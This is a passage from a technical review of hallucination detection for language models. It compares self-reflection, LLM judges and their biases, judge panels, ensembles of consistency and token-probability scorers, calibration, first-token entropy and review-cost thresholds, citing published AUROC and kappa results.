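| CSQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.743 | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| CSQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.769 | 0.506 | 0.583 | – |
| TriviaQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.828 | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.708 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.817 | 0.655 | 0.689 | – |

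Self-reflection improved greatly on mathematics between the two models, but not on trivia or common sense. The explanation gives the model a chance to redo a calculation, but it can't supply a missing fact.

No experiment removes only self-reflection, but the results allow a rough estimate of its contribution. BSDetector without its step-by-step prompt still includes self-reflection and exact matching, which plain sampling lacks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, these two parts together added 0.177 on GSM8K, 0.211 on SVAMP, 0.082 on CSQA and 0.103 on TriviaQA. In the full system, exact matching accounted for only 0.023 to 0.059, so self-reflection probably contributed most of the gain on mathematics and trivia. Its contribution on CSQA is doubtful, since self-reflection alone did no better than guessing there.

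### Too many approvals

Chen and Mueller chose a three-way question because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always gave one above 90. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports the same problem with ratings of overall quality. When 12 judge models were tested on responses to 5,000 prompts, their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and also changed from one run to the next.

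Language models can still be too generous as judges when they can only answer yes or no. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, had four open models answer questions from four datasets and then judge their own answers with a yes or no. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting correct answers and wrong ones. On the MMLU exam questions, Mistral-7B's verdicts were 61.8% accurate, but their macro F1 was only 42.3 out of 100, which suggests that the model gave almost every answer the same verdict.

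External judges can also mark too many answers as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct. The smaller model scored 41% on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Guessing helps in a multiple-choice test, so the true share of correct open answers was probably even lower, and the judge must have accepted many wrong answers.

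### Preference for the judge's own output

Self-preference means that a model rates its own text above text of equal quality from another source. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied self-preference by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summary with one from another model or a human, and also rated individual summaries from one to five.

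When comparing summaries, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own. When rating one summary at a time, which is closer to what a correctness judge does, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed signs of the same preference, while Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from all sources.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a fine-tuned model was at recognition, the more it preferred its own summaries. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. This correlation is consistent with a causal link but, as the researchers acknowledge, cannot prove one. Another explanation is that models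 favour familiar text in general, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that supports it. If so, an external judge might also favour answers from a model trained on similar data.

A self-judge scores only its own model's answers, so a bias toward them that raised every score equally would worsen calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. The bias does more damage to a hallucination score if it mostly helps wrong answers. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *No Free Labels*, which tested judges on questions with definite answers. On average, judges wrongly approved their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models, and the gap was especially large when the judges had no reference answer.

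*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports more reassuring results for a more recent model, Qwen3.6-Plus. Two independent judges reassessed 16,800 answers that the model had already judged, including its own, and the comparison showed no significant preference for its own answers. The small remaining difference changed direction depending on which judge Qwen3.6-Plus was compared with. But most of the answers had a standard form that a program could check, so the finding may not extend to open questions without a known answer.

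### Errors that different models share

Using an external judge removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but a different model can still make the same factual error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

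| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures help to estimate how many errors an external judge would miss. Suppose the judge works out its own answer and approves any response that matches it. Then

$$P(\text{approves}\mid\text{wrong answer}) = P(\text{judge also wrong}\mid\text{wrong answer})\times P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong})$$

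Suppose the judge is wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong, and the two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. The judge then approves 30% of the first model's errors. If they agreed only at the chance rate of one third, it would approve 17%.

Kim and colleagues simulated a judge of this type by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The simulated judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A small, cheap judge used to check a leading model is therefore likely to mark some correct answers as wrong.

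Choosing a judge from another company does little to reduce shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

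Goel and colleagues tested whether shared errors affect actual verdicts. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, each in two forms. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar two models were, and nine judges marked the open answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. The measure of similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. The correction $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Without it, any two accurate models would look alike, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions.

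Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects quality, because the better models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for the nine judges. The researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities, so the study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

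In a separate analysis of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This may make external judges less effective, because they work best when their mistakes differ from those of the model they check.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge depends on having the correct answer. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance but some on mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts labelled each response using a human-written solution, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped responses without a clear majority label, which left 1,036.

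Five of the six models then judged these responses. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts. The last two columns split the questions by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly.

| Judge, with no reference answer | All questions | Judge answered correctly | Judge answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
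| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Four of the five judges were much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Yi 1.5 was about equally poor on questions it had answered correctly and incorrectly. The last column is based on fewer responses for the better judges, and GPT-4o's 0.21 has a margin of error of 0.12.

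The last column matters most for a self-judge, because every wrong answer it needs to catch comes from a question the model got wrong. The overall figure is therefore a poor measure of how well a self-judge detects its own hallucinations.

### Wording, order and chance

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt among the known systematic errors of judges, but there is little direct evidence on how rewording a correctness question changes the verdict. The clearest figures come from comparisons of two texts. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. A correctness judge sees only one answer, so it has no answer order to be affected by, but the order of the options "Correct" and "Incorrect" could still matter.

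Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also change its verdict. In another test, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own, even though the other model or a human had written it. On the other collection, the labels made no clear difference. A judge's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the answer.

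The words "Are you really sure?" in BSDetector's second question suggest that something is wrong, and a model that gives in to the suggestion would lower the score of a true answer. Asking the same neutral question several times avoids this and reduces random variation. Krumdick and colleagues did this, taking the majority of five verdicts at a temperature of 0.7. Repetition cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time, for the same reason that extra samples cannot.

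### Stronger judges

Better models make better judges. In the table above, GPT-4o's overall kappa is almost twice that of Qwen 2.5 7B. In Mi and colleagues' tests, the average macro F1 for self-judging was 47.3 for Mistral-7B and 61.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, but 66.1 for Llama-3.1-70B and 69.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. The two larger models scored about as well as SelfCheckGPT, while the smaller ones scored well below it.

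Similarity also affects stronger judges' marks less. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found a correlation between similarity and marks of 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B.

All these models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which can answer many more of the questions and should therefore misjudge fewer answers. However, when a leading model checks its own answers, the remaining errors are ones it could not avoid, and there is no obvious reason why it should find those easier to recognise.

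### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge may do better if it can work through the problem before giving a verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan used a prompt that allowed no explanation, and their best judge on the SVAMP mathematics problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro checking its own answers, had an AUROC of 0.51. Chen and Mueller's prompt required an explanation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.839 on the same question set. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but it is a reason to be wary of prompts that permit only a single word.

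Krumdick and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which the judge first writes its own full answer and then uses it as the reference. Their judges could already reason before giving a verdict, so the test isolates the effect of the written answer. Kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47 for Phi 4 and from 0.25 to 0.43 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but it rose by only 0.04 for GPT-4o and fell by 0.01 for Yi 1.5.

Having the judge write its own answer helps only when that answer is correct. When GPT-4o chose the better of two responses, its own answer raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on the others. This makes the method poorly suited to detecting hallucinations, because the judge becomes less reliable on the questions it gets wrong.

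### Panels

A panel of judges can reduce errors if its members make different ones. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are on answers that all three misjudge, and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong about 13.1% of the time. If all their errors coincide, the panel is no better than one judge. A panel also gives a finer scale, since the average of three verdicts scored 0, 0.5 or 1 can take seven values.

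The evidence on panels is mixed. Bouchard and Chauhan cite a 2024 study in which a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge and showed less bias towards its own members' output. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.79 with human labels when three judges voted, but those judges had reference answers. Panels remain common in 2026. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, takes the median score of three judges from different developers to reduce the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge.

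*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which studies grading against written criteria, reports less favourable results. On 92 medical gradings where another judge was wrong, three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. The median of the three never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points behind. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers identified the best one from the same data. An operator with labelled answers can find the best judge in advance, but without labels, a panel at least avoids the risk of picking the worst one.

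### Giving the judge something to check against

Language models judge correctness better with a reference answer, and this brings the largest gains. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, a human-written reference raised its kappa from 0.21 to 0.67. Over all questions, even Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with references, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o without them. But an operator who has a reference answer doesn't need a hallucination score for that question.

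Source documents are more often available. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements paired with the documents that should support them. They measured balanced accuracy, which for a judge with two verdicts equals the AUROC formula given earlier. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The documents made more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The test measures how well a judge can tell whether a document supports a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true, so it may understate what a judge can do from memory on well-known facts.

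Kumar and colleagues also examined what happens when a model revises its answer in response to a judge's objections. In question answering, feedback from a judge that saw the question but not the source material made the answers worse. On a test of following instructions, feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while asking the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. Using a closed-book judge's verdict to decide which answers to send to a reviewer is safer than using it to guide revisions.

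The judge's verdict can also have a confidence score. Chen and Mueller had GPT-4 judge trivia answers from Text-Davinci-003, and its verdicts were right 83.67% of the time. Marking every answer correct would have been right about 70% of the time. They then ran BSDetector on GPT-4's verdicts and sent the least confident ones to a human, which corrected more mistakes than sending the same number of randomly chosen verdicts.

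Mi and colleagues trained a classifier on the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict was wrong. When the classifier predicts an error, the method flips the verdict from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes". For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average macro F1 from 61.2 to 73.5. The method needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, so people who can reach the model only through a commercial interface can't use it.

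## How the scorers compare and what combining them adds

Scorers that measure agreement between answers tend to fail on different questions from judges that rate a single answer, so combining the two might beat either one. Testing this requires running every scorer on the same answers, and the broadest tests come from the developers of uqlm, who are evaluating their own package. Chauhan and colleagues disclose that all three of them are current or former CVS Health employees and hold stock or other equity in the company. The package is free and other researchers invented most of its scorers, so the conflict of interest mainly concerns the tunable combination, which the developers proposed themselves.

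### The 2025 experiments

Bouchard and Chauhan used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two of school mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP), two of multiple choice (CSQA and AI2-ARC) and two with open answers (NQ-Open and PopQA). For each question, a model generated an original response and 15 sampled responses at a temperature of 1.0. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, covered only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On SVAMP, the best consistency scorer had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best correctness judge had 0.51, about the same as guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan concluded that scorers based on consistency or token probabilities generally did better than judges.

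A revision that August added GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, bringing the number of combinations of model and question set to 24. It also asked the judges for a confidence from 0 to 100 instead of one of three replies. The results were less one-sided than before. The best single scorer was a black-box consistency scorer in 11 combinations, a judge in 8 and a white-box scorer in 5. Judges probably gained from the finer scale, which produces fewer ties, and from the addition of GPT-4o, which was the best of the three judges in 19 combinations. GPT-4o was also the most accurate model on all six question sets. GPT-3.5 was still close to guessing when it judged GSM8K answers, whichever model had written them.

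Among the consistency scorers, the two that use an NLI model, non-contradiction probability (NCP) and semantic negentropy, led in 18 of the 24 combinations. Most scorers improved with more samples, though each additional sample helped less. For GPT-4o on CSQA, AUROC rose from about 0.55 with one sample to between 0.75 and 0.80 with 15. The exception was BERTScore, which did not improve with extra samples in seven combinations.

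Consistency scorers performed at about chance level on Gemini 1.5 Flash's multiple-choice answers, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.56. The samples matched the original response 99% of the time on CSQA and almost always on AI2-ARC. A score based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AI2-ARC. Token probabilities can distinguish an option with a probability of 0.99 from one with 0.9999, but fifteen samples rarely can, because both options will usually come up every time.

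Bouchard and Chauhan report that the combination of scorers did better than any of its components in 18 of the 24 AUROC comparisons and 16 of the 24 F1 comparisons. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published their paper later in 2025.

### What an F1 of 0.89 means

Because Bouchard and Chauhan compute F1 for finding correct answers, a detector that passes everything can get a high score. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, its score is

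$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

When 70% of a model's answers are correct, accepting every answer as correct gives an F1 of 0.82. The best consistency scorer for Gemini 1.0 Pro on SVAMP had an F1 of 0.89, which looks only slightly better than using no detector.

The real difference is much larger. That scorer had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.91. If 700 of 1,000 answers were correct, it would pass about 637 correct answers and 104 wrong ones. It would therefore catch about 196 of the 300 wrong answers but also flag 63 correct ones. A detector that passes everything would catch none of the wrong answers.

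F1 can also be high for a scorer that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Bouchard and Chauhan chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, and that threshold can be low enough to accept every answer. If 70% of the answers are correct, even a judge with an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, would get an F1 of about 0.82. On AI2-ARC the best scorers reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 with a recall of 1.00, mostly because the questions were easy. An F1 of 0.54 for Gemini 1.0 Pro on PopQA is more impressive, because the model got only 15% of those questions right and accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 0.26.

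Bouchard and Chauhan also report the accuracy of the answers that remain after filtering, which is easier to interpret. With a threshold of 0.6, the best consistency scorer raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on PopQA from 15% to 69%. The best white-box scorer raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K from 55% to 81%. This measure doesn't include how many answers remain, which an operator would also need to know.

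### How to combine scores

The simplest combination is a weighted average. With $K$ scorers that return $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for an answer $y$, the combined score is

$$s(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

BSDetector uses fixed weights. Bouchard and Chauhan instead choose the weights using answers already graded as right or wrong. A search program tries many sets of weights and keeps the one that performs best on those answers.

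A combined score can give NCP weight $w$ and a judge weight $1-w$. In the Eiffel Tower example, the true answer "1889" has an NCP of 0.776, and the false answer "1887", repeated in every sample, has an NCP of about 1. If the judge gives the true answer 1 and the false answer 0, the true answer ranks higher when $0.776w + (1-w) > w$, which holds for any $w$ below about 0.82. If the graded set contains many repeated errors that the judge detects, tuning will shift weight to the judge. If the judge instead gives "1887" a 1 and "1889" a 0, no choice of $w$ will rank the true answer first.

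The operator can tune the weights for AUROC and then pick a threshold, or tune both together for F1. But when most answers are correct, joint tuning can produce a threshold that passes nearly all answers, as described above.

Chauhan and colleagues compared the weighted average with three other methods. Logistic regression also adds up weighted scores, but it then converts the total into a probability:

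$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta_1 s_1+\dots+\beta_K s_K)}}$$

The coefficients $\beta_k$ can take any value, including negative ones, and the constant $b$ lets the model lower every score if all the scorers are overconfident. A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of cut-offs, so the forest can learn, for example, to give agreement weight only when token probabilities are also high. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

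### The 2026 robustness study

Chauhan and colleagues tested these four methods in August 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their nine datasets covered mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, Python programming, and long answers about rivers and edible mushrooms. They drew ten samples per question. For each of 25 random splits, they trained on 70% of the answers and tested on the rest. A language model graded everything except the programs, which the researchers ran against test cases.

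The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, counting the two programming sets as one. The researchers describe this comparison as hard on ensembles because they picked the best single scorer using the test results, which an operator could not do in advance. But taking the best of four ensembles in each case favours the ensembles in the same way. A fairer test uses one ensemble method throughout. By the paper's figures, rounded to two decimals, logistic regression was ahead of the best single scorer in 25 combinations, level in 5 and behind in 2.

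Combining scorers gives modest gains, too small to make a detector useful if it is close to guessing. On the five short-answer datasets, the best ensemble beat the best single scorer by 0.03 on average, with differences ranging from −0.01 to 0.07. For programs, the gain was 0.01 or 0.02.

Some of the gain from combining scorers appears with about 100 labelled answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, logistic regression after 200 to 300 and random forests after 300 to 500. In the long-answer tests, gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more data. Logistic regression is the safest choice for a small set, and Chauhan and colleagues recommend it overall.

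An ensemble needs labelled examples of both right and wrong answers, so the total number of labels can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94% of the questions in the mathematics set BigMath correctly, so 100 labelled answers would include only about six errors. This was one of two combinations of model and question set where the ensemble was not the best scorer. The other was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where only 8% of answers were right. Ensembles did help on other imbalanced sets, so imbalance is at most part of the explanation, but an operator with an accurate model should label more than 100 answers.

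The researchers also trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on another from the same field, for example training on one set of mathematics problems and testing on the other. The transferred ensemble beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and lost in 3. It never scored more than 0.03 below an ensemble trained on the target dataset. They did not test transfer between fields, such as from mathematics to trivia, or between language models.

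Other groups have also found that combinations help. Chauhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bakman and colleagues in which linear ensembles beat the best single method with as few as 100 labelled answers. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multiple Uncertainty Sources* (2026) merges tables of answer comparisons from several sources, such as NLI models, and reports better results than existing methods on three question sets.

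### Ensembles without token probabilities

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the short-answer tests with restricted sets of scorers. These are the average AUROCs over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Scorers available | Best single scorer | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Black-box scorers | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All scorers | 0.79 | 0.82 |

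Combining token-probability scores adds little because they all summarise the same few numbers. The black-box ensemble beat the best black-box scorer in 19 of 20 combinations. Chauhan and colleagues are somewhat generous in describing it as nearly as effective as the full ensemble. It scores 0.03 lower on average, which is as much as combining scorers gained, and it beat the best scorer of any kind in only 10 of the 20 combinations.

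Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the paper reports 0.828 for the best black-box scorer and 0.818 for the best scorer of any kind. The second figure could not be lower if both came from the same test answers and selection method, because scorers of any kind include the black-box ones.

### Are judges still worse?

The study's detailed results show how individual scorers compare on models newer than those of 2025 but still well behind the best models of late 2026. The table averages AUROC over the four models. BigMath and OpenR1 are mathematics sets, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions.

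| Scorer | BigMath | OpenR1 | DROP | HotpotQA | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Entailment probability | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Exact match rate | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
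| Logistic regression ensemble | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

NCP and entailment scored almost the same, so the treatment of "neutral" hardly mattered for these short answers. Both did clearly better than BERTScore, which also scored below exact matching. BERTScore's worst result was 0.52 for GPT-4o mini on BigMath, where exact matching scored 0.53 and NCP 0.74. NCP may have done better there because differences in the form of the answers affect NLI less than they affect BERTScore and exact matching.

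The 2025 conclusion still holds for judges that state their confidence. When the model rated its own answer on a six-point scale, it did worse than NCP in 19 of 20 combinations. The conclusion holds less well for P(True), which beat NCP in 6 of 20 combinations, mostly on mathematics. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to OpenR1, P(True) scored 0.86 and NCP scored 0.67, but on the same model's answers to SimpleQA, P(True) scored 0.64 and NCP scored 0.81.

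Both judges in the study are self-judges, so its results don't show whether a stronger external model would do better, as GPT-4o often did in 2025. Someone who has only the text of the answers cannot use P(True), but NCP or entailment is still a better choice than asking the model how sure it is.

### Calibration

Single scorers were often badly calibrated. GPT-4o mini answered 8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but BERTScore's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.85 implies an average confidence of about 0.93. Non-contradiction probability (NCP) had a lower ECE of 0.34, but its scores were still far too high.

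The same scorers have low ECE on easy questions, but this is weak evidence that they can tell right answers from wrong ones. BERTScore had an ECE of 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, where nearly all its scores were high and 94% of the answers were right. A program that returned 0.94 for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on that set but would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A low ECE is informative only together with AUROC, preferably on questions of mixed difficulty.

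Ensembles improve calibration more than ranking. The best ensemble's ECE never exceeded 0.06, and it was lower than every individual scorer's in 29 of 32 combinations. The weighted average is an exception, with an ECE of 0.31 to 0.42 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for logistic regression. A weighted average can never fall below its lowest component score, and the researchers tuned it only to rank answers. Logistic regression learns from the labels how often answers with given scores are right.

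That advantage depends on the live questions resembling the labelled ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 31% of SimpleQA questions. An ensemble trained on HotpotQA might rank SimpleQA answers well and still overstate its confidence in almost all of them. The transfer tests would not show this because they used AUROC, which measures only ranking.

### One answer instead of eleven

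If sampling only estimates how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, it may be cheaper to read the probabilities directly. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score that uses only the first meaningful token of a single answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to one and compute

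$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose again that each year is one token and that the model gives 1889, 1887 and 1890 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then $H$ is 0.90 and $\varphi$ is 0.80. A model choosing evenly among five years would still have a $\varphi$ of 0.65, so the useful part of the scale is near the top. This doesn't affect AUROC.

They compared this score with semantic agreement, the share of ten samples that an NLI model groups with the original response. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of two sets.

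| Question set | First token | Semantic agreement | Exact wording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Average AUROC | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.700 |

The first-token score did at least as well as sampling and required about one eleventh as much generated text. Its advantage over semantic agreement was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang say only that it matches sampling. Adding semantic agreement to the first-token score raised AUROC by 0.021 on average. So for short factual answers from models of this kind, a single answer already contains most of the information that sampling measures.

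The method depends heavily on the form of the answer. In the reply "It opened in 1889", the first word contains no information about the year. Even the bare answer "1889" can cause trouble, because many models split long numbers into several tokens. If the first token is "188", both 1889 and 1887 start with it, and the model's uncertainty between them appears only in the next token. Scores that cover the whole answer avoid this problem.

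It also depends on the model. Chauhan and colleagues did not test the first-token score, but they tested six related scores that use a single answer. This table shows the average AUROC over the five short-answer datasets, using the best scorer of each type for each dataset.

| Model | Token probabilities of one answer | Black-box scorers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.73 |
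| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Ten extra samples did not improve the scores on average for the two GPT models. They helped a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially on SimpleQA, where token probabilities scored 0.54 and entailment between samples scored 0.85. Gemini got 54% of those questions right, but the calibration figures imply that it assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer.

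Chauhan and colleagues do not explain why the model families differ. One plausible reason is that Gemini 2.5 models can reason before they reply. Such a model may settle on a year such as 1887 in its reasoning, and the token probabilities in its answer then show only that it is copying its own conclusion. Sampling again reruns the reasoning and may produce a different year. If this is right, sampling will remain useful for reasoning models, which now include most leading ones, and results from small models that answer immediately will not carry over to them. An operator can check by comparing both types of score on the same labelled answers.

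### A comparison from outside

Fewer independent studies compare the main types of scorer side by side. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions in each of three subject areas. Cherif works for Sofrecom, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Orange, not for CVS Health.

Asking the model to evaluate its own answer achieved an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.638 for consistency between five samples. This is the reverse of the usual order in the uqlm studies. Three other methods, including semantic entropy and a language-model judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

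This is weak evidence against consistency scoring. The test used a scorer that is not in uqlm, one that splits each response into claims and measures the overlap between the sets. The models were also very small. The share of hallucinated answers differed by a factor of 37 between subject areas, so in at least one area no more than about 5 of the 200 answers can have been hallucinations. When areas this different are pooled, AUROC partly measures whether a method scores one subject higher than another. The reversed scores are still a useful warning that, on a new model, a scorer can rate hallucinated answers as more reliable than correct ones. A few dozen labelled answers would reveal this.

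### Thresholds and cost

With a well-calibrated score, an operator can derive the threshold from costs. Suppose a missed hallucination costs $c$ and a human review costs $r$. Reviewing an answer with confidence $s$ is worthwhile if the expected loss from letting it through, $(1-s)c$, is greater than $r$, which gives the rule

$$\text{review if } s < 1 - \frac{r}{c}$$

The threshold is 0.95 if a mistake costs twenty times as much as a review, and 0.5 if it costs twice as much. The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error in the answers they review and that the scores are calibrated. Raw NCP and BERTScore are not calibrated, so the operator should try several thresholds on labelled answers and count the missed errors and unnecessary reviews at each.

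The amount of computation depends mainly on whether the system samples extra responses. A self-judge needs only one more call, while ten samples require ten more generations. All the consistency scorers can share the same samples, so a system that already computes NCP can add exact matching, BERTScore and cosine similarity without generating more text. An ensemble therefore takes little more computation than its most demanding scorer.

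In Bouchard and Chauhan's 2025 experiments, generating and scoring responses to 1,000 questions, with 15 samples per question, took half an hour to three hours on a machine with one modest graphics processor, or about 2 to 11 seconds per question.

A system can also save money by sampling only some of the time. Gabriel and Wang suggest checking the first-token score first and sending low-confidence answers on to retrieval, verification or a person. Cherif describes a method that routes each input to a cheaper or more expensive detector, and reports that it cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. Both approaches save the most on answers that look safe, so errors the model makes with full confidence get only the cheapest check.

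The other expense is labelling, but Chauhan and colleagues point out that an operator needs graded answers even to find out which single scorer works best, and can use the same answers to train an ensemble. The operator may need new labels when the provider updates the model, because a change in how much its samples vary, or in how it assigns token probabilities, would alter the scores on which the weights and threshold depend.

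## Language models that grade the benchmarks

A scorer's AUROC depends on the labels that mark each answer as right or wrong, so labeling errors change it even when the scorer stays the same. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed 67 papers that test uncertainty scorers and found that 61 of them used automated labels. The most common method, used in 26 papers, was to have a language model grade each answer against a reference. Only 14 of the 61 papers checked their automated labels against human judgments.

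### Older ways to label answers

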